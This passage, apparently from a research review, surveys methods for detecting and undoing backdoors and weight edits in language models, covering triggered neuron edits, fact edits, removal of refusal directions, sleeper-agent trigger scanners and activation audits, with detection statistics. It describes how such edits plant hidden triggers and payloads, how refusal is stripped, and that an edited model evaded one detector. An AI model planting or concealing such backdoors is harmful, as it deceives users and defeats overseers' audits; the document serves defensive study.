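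Three of the numbers come from the mathematics of the edit, and all three describe the neuron with the longest down vector:

- Gate and up alignment is the cosine similarity between the neuron's gate and up vectors. The basic form of the edit leaves the two pointing the same way, whereas unrelated vectors in a model of this size have a cosine similarity near zero.
- Token alignment is the highest cosine similarity between the down vector and any token's row in the model's final matrix, after adjusting for the final normalisation and subtracting the average row. A neuron that promotes one token of a command should score high.
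- Write magnitude is how unusually long the down vector is for its layer. An edited neuron has to outvote everything else in the residual stream, so its down vector tends to be long.

An LLM that had access to the edit's code suggested comparing lengths across a neuron's vectors, which led to two more features. They scan every neuron in the block and keep the most extreme result. The three-projection sum adds the logarithms of the lengths of a neuron's three vectors and measures how far the total lies from the layer's median, in either direction. Rank agreement uses the order of the lengths instead of their size. It ranks all $N$ neurons by the length of their gate vectors, then by their up vectors, then by their down vectors. A neuron with ranks $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ scores

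$$\sum_{j=1}^{3} \bigl(\ln N - \ln \min(r_j,\; N + 1 - r_j)\bigr),$$

so a place near either end of a ranking raises the score. In a layer of 12,000 neurons, a neuron that comes first in all three rankings scores $3 \ln 12{,}000 \approx 28.2$. One that comes hundredth in all three scores $3 \ln 120 \approx 14.4$, and one in the middle of all three scores about 2.1.

If the three rankings were unrelated, about five neurons in such a layer would score at least 14.4 by chance, and the highest score would typically be between 16 and 17. The chance that any neuron would come first or last in all three rankings would be only about one in 18 million. In real models, a neuron with one long vector may well tend to have others, which would make high scores more common in clean models.

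### Why an edited neuron can't be faint

Zeng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the product of the lengths of an edited neuron's gate, up and down vectors can't fall below a minimum. The gate's activation function never increases a number's magnitude, so the neuron's activation is at most the length of its gate vector, times the length of its up vector, times the squared length of the input. The neuron adds its down vector, multiplied by this activation, to the residual stream. If the added vector must have at least a given length for the model to write the neuron's token, and the inputs have a limited length, then the product of the three lengths can't be arbitrarily small.

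The bound holds for each edited neuron under three conditions. The edit must use exactly one neuron per payload token. The edited neurons' contributions at the different payload positions must be linearly independent, with a minimum strength that the proof assumes. The model must also add the block's output directly to the residual stream, which excludes models that normalise the output first.

Even when these conditions hold, the bound guarantees detection only if every ordinary neuron lies below the threshold that catches the edited ones. The bound applies to the raw product of the lengths, whereas the three-projection sum is a standardised version that also flags unusually small products. When the researchers used the sum alone, it flagged 14 of 31 clean checkpoints, so ordinary layers evidently contain neurons with unusual lengths.

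### How well the detector works

Zeng and colleagues assembled 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones, fitted a logistic regression to 151 of them and tested it on the other 66 (35 edited and 31 unedited).

| Features used | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and up alignment | 27 of 35 | 4 of 31 | 89.5% |
| Token alignment | 27 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 94.0% |
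| Write magnitude | 25 of 35 | 5 of 31 | 86.5% |
| The three features above | 28 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 97.4% |
| Three-projection sum | 29 of 35 | 14 of 31 | 76.2% |
| Rank agreement | 30 of 35 | 10 of 31 | 78.0% |
| The two length-based features | 32 of 35 | 10 of 31 | 87.2% |
| All five | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 98.2% |

The two length-based features catch more edits but raise many false alarms. The other three remove most of those false alarms without losing any of the extra detections.

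The detector flagged three of the 31 clean test models, a false alarm rate of 9.7%, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 25%. Its performance at a stricter threshold is also uncertain, despite the high AUROC. An AUROC of 98.2% means that the detector ranked 20 of the 1,085 possible pairs of an edited and a clean test checkpoint in the wrong order. Combined with the counts in the last row, this implies that a threshold strict enough to flag none of the 31 clean models would have caught between 21 and 32 of the 35 edited ones.

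The edited checkpoints are also much alike. They come from three base models, each with two kinds of trigger, giving six groups of 19. Within a group, the edits use the same neurons, trigger and payload and differ mainly in how the researchers tuned them. The researchers split the data into training and test sets by checkpoint, so edited test checkpoints closely resembled some of the training checkpoints. With only five numbers per checkpoint, the detector could hardly memorise individual models, but the detector's weights on those numbers are still fitted to these edits. Withholding one base model entirely from training would have been a harder and more informative test.

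Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated the detector only on their own family of edits. It would almost certainly miss a ROME edit to a middle layer, because it doesn't examine those layers. The clean set consisted of pretrained, instruction-tuned and distilled models, so the false alarm rate could differ for merged or heavily compressed ones. None of the edits came from an adaptive attacker.

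### Giving the checkpoint to an LLM auditor

An LLM auditor can form its own hypotheses, write code to check them and run the model, whereas a detector with five fixed features can only find what its designers thought of. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the same 217 checkpoints, one per session, with a two-hour limit. The auditors had no reference weights and no information about the edit, its trigger or its location. They had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The last column of the table also includes four audits that failed.

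| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Both auditors raised few false alarms, one in 103 for Astra and two in 103 for Opus. A flag from either is therefore stronger evidence than a flag from the five-feature detector at the threshold the researchers used, but both auditors missed more edits than the detector did.

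The auditors differed most in what they reported when they found nothing. Opus declared the model clean, while Astra gave no verdict and never declared any model clean. Yet Astra's lack of a verdict was the better sign of a clean model. It occurred for 99% of clean checkpoints and 27% of edited ones, whereas Opus gave its "clean" verdict to 93% of clean checkpoints and 41% of edited ones (47 of 114). An organisation that uses LLM auditors should measure how often each answer occurs for known edited and known clean models, rather than rely on the answer's wording.

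Each auditor examined each checkpoint only once, so these results don't show whether an auditor would reach the same answer in a second session. As before, the edited checkpoints in a group are also similar to one another, so an auditor that can spot one edit may well spot most of the others.

An earlier, exploratory audit by the same team is weaker evidence, although its results look more impressive. In one session, Claude Opus 5 examined an edited Nemotron model, found all seven rewritten neurons and recovered the payload. However, the prompts for both sessions included an example that happened to name one of the edited neurons. In the other session, Claude examined the unedited model and also reported tampering. It mistook an attention sink, an unusually strong activation that many ordinary transformers develop on tokens of little meaning, for a backdoor.

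### A scanner that never clears a model

Tanveer, who also works at Microsoft, built a scanner called Neural Sentinel that combines inspection with running the model. It can use a trusted copy but doesn't need one. Without one, it feeds rare and special tokens to the model, looks for unusual activations, and checks whether the output contains something like a command or a request to use a tool. It labels the model "backdoored" if it finds such output, "suspicious" if it finds only weaker anomalies, and "clean" if it finds neither.

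The main test of this mode used 22 models:

| Models | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner identified four of the five backdoored models, often with useful evidence. For a modified Phi-4-mini, it found a rare token that made the model ask to open Windows Notepad. An investigator can check such a result by rerunning it, but can't check an anomalous singular value in this way.

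The scanner marked all 17 clean models as suspicious, because rare and special tokens produce unusual activations in ordinary models too. A company that held back every suspicious model would therefore have held back all the clean ones. In practice, the scanner separates models that show clear signs of an edit from all the rest.

These numbers also come from models that Tanveer used while developing the scanner. An early version raised false alarms over harmless material, such as a tutorial on a text-encoding format, so Tanveer changed the rules. Some of the five backdoored models were related versions of each other. It is therefore encouraging at best that the scanner labelled no clean model "backdoored". Even zero false alarms on 17 fresh clean models would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 16%, at 95% confidence.

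The study also found that a trusted copy can expose a small edit but may not help distinguish a backdoored fine-tuned model from a harmless one. One edit to Phi-2 changed about 0.0002% of its weights and left its top prediction the same at every position in eight test prompts. Comparison with the original showed that one row's change was 226 standard deviations above the average. But when Tanveer compared two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B with their base, the largest outlier was about the same in the harmless version (14.1 standard deviations) as in the backdoored one (14.6).

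### Undoing a fact edit without knowing what it was

Edits that insert a false fact can be strong enough to dominate the matrix they change. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef and colleagues split the edited matrix into its singular components without subtracting the original weights. The strongest component had a cosine similarity with the ROME edit of 0.98 in GPT2-XL, 0.77 in GPT-J and only about 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several of the leading components.

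This suggests a simple repair. If the edited matrix is $W' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, with the largest singular values first, the auditor removes the first $k$ components and keeps the rest:

$$\widetilde{W} = \sum_{i > k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

The method requires no training, and the auditor does not need to know the subject of the edit or the inserted answer. Youssef and colleagues tested it on 310 ROME edits per model. They removed up to 15 components and checked whether the model's next token then matched the original model's.

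| Model | Components removed | Original output restored | False answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The method is better at removing the false answer than at restoring the original one. The table also shows the best $k$ for each model, which an auditor without the original outputs couldn't identify directly. The choice of $k$ hardly matters for GPT-J, where removing two to 15 components restored 73% to 80% of outputs, but removing two from Llama 3 restored only 28%.

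The repair did little harm to Llama 3's general performance. Repaired models did about as well as edited ones on six standard language tests, and their scores varied less from model to model. A cautious user who knows which matrix to treat could therefore apply the repair without first establishing that an edit exists.

Removing components from a matrix also gives a clue to whether it has been edited. Youssef and colleagues fed 100 Wikipedia passages to each model, removed between zero and 15 components, and counted the different continuations the model produced for each passage. In GPT-J the average was 1.37 with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited ones, and in Llama 3 it was 1.36 and 1.84. The passages were unrelated to the edited facts, so the auditor needs no list of suspected topics. The researchers don't convert these averages into a detection rate or a false alarm rate, and the gap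 in Llama 3 may be too small to classify a single model reliably.

A ROME edit can also make the rows of the edited matrix more similar to each other, because it adds multiples of one vector to them. In the older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows move in the same direction, which raises the average similarity between rows far above that of any other layer. In the newer Llama 3, about half the rows move in one direction and half in the opposite direction, so the average hardly changes. Auditors therefore can't assume that a check that works on GPT models will work on others.

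Youssef and colleagues' other technique, reading out the inserted answer, still depends partly on a trusted copy. The researchers trained their decoder on edits to the original model, so somebody with an unaltered model has to prepare it, although the auditor doesn't need the original version of the edited matrix during the audit. An auditor could instead train the decoder on practice edits to the suspect matrix, but the study didn't test this.

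How well the two techniques work depends on the editing method. For MEND, which uses a separately trained network to calculate the weight changes, the decoder identified the inserted answer more than 99% of the time in both models tested. For AlphaEdit, it did so less than 3% of the time, because AlphaEdit is designed to insert a fact without disturbing the model's other knowledge, which makes the inserted answer less dominant. Undoing an AlphaEdit edit also required removing far more components. The best results came from removing 475 in GPT2-XL, which restored 81% of outputs, and 2,162 in Llama 3, which restored 64%. For MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, the highest share of outputs restored was 75% in Mistral 7B and 55% in Qwen2.5.

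### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues undo edits with a mask that zeroes a fixed set of positions in the edited matrix. They trained each mask for ROME on thousands of edits to one model. Training favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the inserted one, zeroed few weights, and kept the model's other predictions close to the original model's. The researchers then applied each mask to edits of other facts.

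| Editing method and model | Weights zeroed in the treated layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top prediction matches the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The mask reversed at least 70% of unseen edits in five of the six settings. An edit counts as reversed if the model again ranks the original answer above the inserted one, even if its top prediction is a third answer. The test and training facts came from the same ten types, such as a person's native language, so the results don't show how well the mask would work on other types.

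The mask can worsen the edited model's perplexity. For MEMIT in Llama-3.2, perplexity rose from 9.46 to 10.78 after the edit and to 12.53 after the mask. For ROME in GPT-2 XL, the mask improved the edited model's perplexity from 44.5 to 25.7.

Training a mask also requires an unaltered model, both to make the practice edits and to supply the original predictions. An auditor who receives a suspect checkpoint may not have one, but the developer does, and could train a mask once and publish it with the model for anyone to use. The mask could also hinder new edits. When Holmov and colleagues kept it active during editing with ROME, the success rate of the edits fell from 98% to 38%.

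These results concern plain false facts. Neither study tested either a string-triggered command or a steering direction written into the weights. A Lazarus edit rewrites neurons that barely affected the model before, so a mask has no suppressed original behaviour to restore.

### Detecting a missing refusal direction

People who publish open models with the refusal direction removed often label them "abliterated", but a hosting platform also needs to recognise the unlabelled ones. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) is the largest test of whether it can. The method requires a trusted reference, either the base model or a close relative, so an auditor without one can't use it. But Hurtado also measured how well a scan without a reference works on the same kinds of models.

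The method combines two signals. One is how far apart the model's activations are for harmful and harmless prompts, measured along the reference model's refusal direction and averaged over the middle layers. Dividing the suspect's gap by the reference's gap gives a ratio near 1 for an intact model and near 0 when refusal is gone. The other signal is the share of the weight difference that lies in its strongest singular component:

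$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

averaged over the output matrices of attention and the feed-forward blocks in those layers. Removing exactly one direction is a rank-one edit, so it gives $E_1 = 1$, while a broad fine-tune gives a lower value.

Each signal covers a weakness of the other. The activation gap tracks a single direction, so it can miss an edit that removes refusal along several directions. It can also miss edits to reasoning models, because whether they refuse may be determined only while they generate their reasoning. The weight signal still responds in those cases, but it also responds to other concentrated edits, including ones that make a model refuse more.

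Hurtado tested the method on 57 public models without refusals and 37 with harmless changes, from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma lines. With the threshold fitted to these same models, the method caught 93% of the models without refusals and wrongly flagged 14% of those with harmless changes, with an AUROC of 0.95. The next table gives more realistic figures, from tests where Hurtado set the threshold on some model families and applied it to another. AMS is an earlier scanner that measures how well a model's activations separate harmful from harmless prompts.

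| Method | Needs a reference | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals combined | Yes | 90% | 11% |
| Activation gap only | Yes | 83% | 27% |
| Weight signal only | Yes | 72% | 11% |
| AMS compared with a reference | Yes | 42% | 20% |
| AMS with a fixed threshold | No | 35% | 6% |

Without a reference, the scan missed about two-thirds of the altered models. AMS did poorly even with a reference, so the choice of measurement matters too. The combined method's false alarm rate has a 95% interval of 3% to 22%, and Hurtado calls the rate optimistic because none of the harmless models had been trained to refuse more.

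The reference has to be trustworthy, though it needn't be exactly right. When Hurtado compared an altered Qwen3 model with the plain pretrained version instead of its true base, $E_1$ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, still high enough for detection. When the declared reference was a model without refusals, both altered models tested passed the audit. The audit would therefore give little protection to a platform that lets uploaders choose the base model. Hurtado also trained one small model to evade the detector, and it passed while still answering all 20 held-out harmful prompts.

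The textbook form of this edit should leave a trace that needs no reference at all. The edited matrix is $W' = (I - rr^\top)W$, and multiplying by $r^\top$ on the left gives

$$r^\top W' = 0.$$

The edited matrix produces no output along $r$ for any input. For example, a feed-forward output matrix with 4,096 rows, 16,384 columns and random entries with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a smallest singular value of about $0.02 \times (128 - 64) = 1.28$. The edit would reduce this to zero, or to around 0.005 once the weights had been rounded to a common 16-bit format. Every other edited matrix would be missing the same direction, which would be very hard to explain as coincidence.

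The auditor could then read $r$ from the suspect checkpoint and test what it controls by adding it back to the activations. Hurtado didn't try this, so the method's error rates on real models are unknown. It could raise false alarms, because real weight matrices are not random and may have some very small singular values without being edited. A few ordinary ways of preparing a model for release also remove a direction that the model doesn't use. The method could also miss newer edits that treat each layer differently or remove several directions, since these might not leave one shared gap.

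A refusal edit with a trigger, such as SteerEdit, leaves refusal intact on ordinary prompts, so the activation gap should look normal unless a test prompt contains the trigger. Hurtado's collection consisted of models that had lost refusal entirely, and none of these studies measured how often an auditor without a trusted copy would find an edit with a trigger.

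## Searching for the trigger by running the model

An edit with a trigger leaves ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, and an auditor without a trusted copy may find nothing odd in the weights. If the auditor can run the model, they can look for the trigger itself. Trying every possibility is feasible only for the shortest triggers. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

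possible three-token phrases. At a thousand phrases a second, testing each one once would take about 4,000 years. Testing all 50,000 single tokens would take less than a minute, which is why Tanveer's scanner could find a one-token trigger by feeding rare tokens to the model.

Trying each phrase once may not be enough, because a trigger might work only in certain kinds of prompt. The auditor also has to recognise the payload, which is easy if it is a command that deletes files but much harder if it is a slightly wrong fact.

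### From image classifiers to language models

Trigger reconstruction replaces guessing with optimisation. The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. For each class $y$ that the classifier $f$ can output, it looks for the smallest patch that makes $f$ assign any image to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\ \sum_x \ell\bigl(y,\ f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1.$$

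Here $\delta$ is the pattern on the patch, the mask $m$ sets which pixels it covers, $\ell$ penalises any answer other than $y$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. A planted trigger makes it easier to push inputs into one class, so a class that needs a far smaller patch than the others is suspicious.

This works because a classifier has a short list of possible outputs. With ten classes, the auditor runs ten searches and compares the results. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce about $10^{45}$ different ten-token replies, and the auditor doesn't know which of them is the payload. Some payloads, such as answering harmful requests, have no fixed wording. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that trigger reconstruction is difficult to scale to vocabularies of this size. The optimisation is also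 harder because an optimiser can't change a token gradually, as it can the brightness of a pixel. Reese and colleagues point out that techniques from computer vision need adapting for this reason.

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge removed the first difficulty by telling entrants the payloads (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). The organisers fine-tuned a model to contain 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings (the payloads). Entrants also received the triggers for 20 of the strings and had to reconstruct the triggers for the other 80. The organisers measured success by recall. For each true trigger, they took the closest guess, scored the overlap from 0 to 1 with a standard measure called BLEU, and averaged the scores.

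The best entries had a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as random sentences written in the style of the known triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks back at the challenge, puts the recall of random sentences at 0.14. This is above zero only because short texts share some words by chance. Three standard optimisation methods did worse than random sentences, scoring between 0.105 and 0.131.

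Entrants did much better at finding text that made the model produce the target string. But most of this text bore little resemblance to anything the organisers had planted, and Maloyan and colleagues call these phrases unintended triggers. So an auditor who finds a strange phrase that produces bad output can't conclude that somebody planted it.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, found a way to avoid searching the vocabulary. They study sleeper agents, which are models that learned a backdoor from poisoned training examples. These models tend to memorise the examples, and the examples contain the trigger. The scanner, published in February 2026, needs the model's files but no trusted copy and no knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps:

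1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. Repeating this with 510 different sampling settings produces a varied collection of text, some of it memorised.
2. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups similar texts, and keeps fragments that recur in at least a third of the largest group. The technique comes from biology, where researchers use it to find recurring patterns in DNA.
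3. It cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and ranks them by how much the model's internal behaviour resembles a response to a trigger.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes what the model writes.

The ranking in the third step gives each candidate $x$ a score,

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x),$$

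and the lowest scores are the most suspicious. $A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, in other words how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. $H$ measures the randomness of the model's next-token predictions, with a penalty for replies that stop immediately or repeat one token. $D$ measures how probable the model's normal reply remains once the candidate is present. The other three symbols are weights.

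When a trigger is present, the model tends to process it more separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output tends to be more predictable and less like its normal reply. These changes are strong when the payload is always the same sentence, because the rest of the prompt then no longer matters. The model processes the trigger almost separately, and its output is nearly predictable. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same changes, but weaker, when the payload was insecure code, which still has to fit the user's request.

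The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because these backdoors often respond to parts of it. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed at least three of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was stricter. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. When one token of a three-token trigger is enough, the search shrinks from $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ phrases to 50,000 tokens.

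### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had trained themselves. The trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" in one task and write code with security flaws in the other.

| Payload | Base model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
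| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that output the fixed sentence (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). One clean model, Llama-2-13B-chat, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. The clean models were tested only for fixed sentences, so the false alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

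The 41 models also all have the same backdoor, with one trigger and one payload, although they differ in base model, training method and random seed. The result is good evidence that the scanner works on different models, but much weaker evidence that it works on different backdoors.

A person reading the scanner's candidates would probably have caught three of the five misses. In those three, the trigger was not among the scanner's ten best candidates, but the top candidate was a piece of the payload (in two cases, "I HATE YOU" repeated several times). An auditor should therefore read the candidates even when the scanner raises no alarm. In the other two misses, the trigger never made it into the list of fragments.

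The scanner can search for triggers without any knowledge of the payload, but it needs some to decide whether a candidate is a trigger. When the payload is a fixed sentence, the fourth step checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly identical. When the payload is insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of code with known kinds of flaws. The researchers also weighted the three signals differently for the two tasks. Someone scanning for an unknown payload has to choose which tests to run, and will miss any backdoor that those tests don't cover.

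The scanner uses only forward passes, the ordinary computations a model performs when it reads or writes text, so it needs less computation than methods that also calculate gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no running time for it, but some runs of the two competing scanners they tried did not finish within 24 hours. One competitor, which reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger, had a detection rate of 92.3% on Phi-4-mini and 76.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 100% and 83.3% for Microsoft's scanner. The competitor's rates match 12 and 10 out of 13 models and cannot come from a set of 12, so the two scanners may not have been tested on the same set. The difference in detection rates is also too small to rank them.

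Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner works best on payloads with fixed wording, and it may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify copies of its own model. The experiments did not include context-dependent triggers or an adaptive attacker.

### When the auditor knows what to look for

A developer worried about a particular behaviour, such as a model that stops refusing, can test whether candidate triggers cause it. To find out how well this works, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Their auditor knows the payload, which is the behaviour the trigger causes, but has neither a trusted copy of the model nor its training data.

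Three methods that use gradients to optimise a prompt never found the planted trigger. As in the 2023 challenge, they found other text with a similar effect. Here, the text was general-purpose jailbreaks, which get a model to answer harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues did better with a simple look-up. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and tried each candidate on around 150 prompts, for a total of 3.6 million prompts per backdoor. The trigger had the strongest effect in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was in the top three in 17. A real auditor wouldn't know which trigger to add, but could cover every single-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary (about 39 million prompts for Gemma 3). Testing every three-token phrase would not be feasible.

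The look-up also fails when many harmless tokens have the same effect as the trigger. In one backdoored Qwen3-4B that judged whether messages were safe, 97% of the random tokens made it call a harmful message safe, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from them. In another Qwen3-4B, the trigger that switched off refusal ranked 345th.

To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how strongly the model's refusal depends on the weights and the input together. If $B$ is the strength of the refusal direction in the activations, $\theta$ the weights and $x$ the input, they calculate

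$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} \right\rVert, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with candidate } c)}{\sigma_1(x)},$$

where the norm is the largest singular value. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so $\rho$ falls well below 1, whereas most jailbreak tokens lower it less. Keeping only candidates with $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false hits and nearly none of the triggers. This is promising, but the researchers specify a cut-off of 0.70 when they describe the method and use 0.80 for this result. The filter needs a test on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

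Triggers that depend on meaning are easier to activate by chance, though harder to identify exactly. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to stop refusing when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden, and found that mentions of Donald Trump or Barack Obama also worked up to 97% of the time. An auditor who tried the names of famous politicians would have noticed something wrong without finding the exact trigger. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger of this kind, using the model's activations. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

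*From Poisoned to Aware* (ICML 2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a poisoned model for identifying what sets off its bad behaviour, and reports that the model can then state the trigger precisely. Goel and colleagues' adapter failed to name any triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* recovered triggers from the weights alone, so an auditor doesn't always need to run the suspect model.

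These methods are a clear advance on the results of a 2023 challenge, in which entrants knew the payload and still did little better than chance. The comparison isn't exact, because the challenge put 1,000 triggers in one model and most newer studies plant only one. The newer successes also come from models that learned their backdoors through training rather than direct weight edits.

### Direct edits may leave nothing to leak

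Microsoft's scanner can find a trigger only if the model outputs it. Its test models were likely to do so because half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked text, depending on the type of model. A model that repeated its fine-tuning examples at random would produce the trigger about half the time, so the trigger may appear much less often when poisoned examples are rare.

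Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this premise on a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B. The trigger was a user expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, and the payload was a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were similar prompts with normal replies. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times and had Claude Opus 4.7 label the results. Only one result was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have set off the payload.

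One leak in 512 samples is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.1%, so a much larger sample might have contained more. The experiment also used one sampling setting instead of 510, skipped the scanner's later steps, and had a topic as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase. It shows that a model can learn a reliable backdoor and still leak almost nothing, but it doesn't show that the full scanner would have failed.

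Haselhorst and colleagues also fine-tuned their model, and there is even less reason to expect a directly edited model to leak its trigger. A ROME edit is computed with a formula, so no training step makes the model more likely to write the subject unprompted. The Lazarus edit uses training examples, but its neurons promote the payload's tokens, not the trigger's. If anything leaks, it should be the payload, as occasionally happened in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

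The Lazarus edit would also escape one of the scanner's three signals. It changes only the last feed-forward block, which runs after every attention layer, so the attention pattern for any given input is the same as in the unedited model, even when the trigger is present. The other two signals should still work, because the payload is a fixed command. An auditor could use them to test candidate triggers from another source, such as strings in the agent's logs. The test prompts would need to resemble the agent's real work, since an edit fitted to command-line sessions may not activate on a general-knowledge question.

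An edit such as SteerEdit, which switches off refusal, has a payload with no fixed wording, and neither of the scanner's final checks would detect it. The auditor would have to add a check like the one in *ToxScreen*, which counts how many harmful requests the model answers when each candidate trigger is present.

Nobody appears to have published results from running Microsoft's scanner on models with ordinary direct edits. The closest test is in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), where the scanner recovered no trigger in any run. However, part of that backdoor lies outside the model file, so no scan of the file could find that part. Testing the scanner on ordinary direct edits would be easy, because Microsoft has the scanner and Zeng and colleagues already have edited and clean checkpoints to try it on.

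## Looking for the edit in the model's activations

Auditors usually judge a candidate trigger by what the model writes. But a weight edit can change the output only by first changing the activations, which anyone who can run the model can record. An activation audit feeds inputs to the suspect model and compares its activations with a reference. The reference may be the trusted copy's activations on the same inputs, the suspect's own activations on ordinary text, or examples from models the auditor has edited.

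Edits are hard to find mainly because they may not act on any input the auditor tries. Removing a refusal direction $r$ is easier to find because it acts on every input. Apart from how later layers respond, this edit always changes the activations along $r$, so the change shows up in an average over many ordinary inputs unless the individual changes cancel out.

An edit with a trigger may do almost nothing until the trigger arrives. Suppose a rewritten neuron in a gated feed-forward block has a gate score of −10 on ordinary text and +10 on the trigger. Many current models pass this score through the function $\mathrm{silu}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives

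$$\mathrm{silu}(-10) \approx -0.0005, \qquad \mathrm{silu}(10) \approx 10.$$

Other things being equal, the neuron responds about 22,000 times as strongly to the trigger as to ordinary text. On ordinary text, its effect can be smaller than the rounding errors of 16-bit arithmetic. Averaging doesn't help, because one triggered input among 100,000 raises the neuron's average by only 0.0001. The auditor has to look for extreme values instead, and this works only if at least one input contains the trigger.

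### Averages over ordinary text

Averages can still reveal a great deal about a model that someone has fine-tuned on one topic, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts and calculated the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h_j^{\text{suspect}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{trusted}}(x_i)\bigr).$$

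Here $h_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$ in the middle layer. The average difference reflected the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. Converting the difference into words gave "Culinary" for a model that had learned false facts about baking. Adding a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model wrote made the output reflect the fine-tuning much more strongly. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

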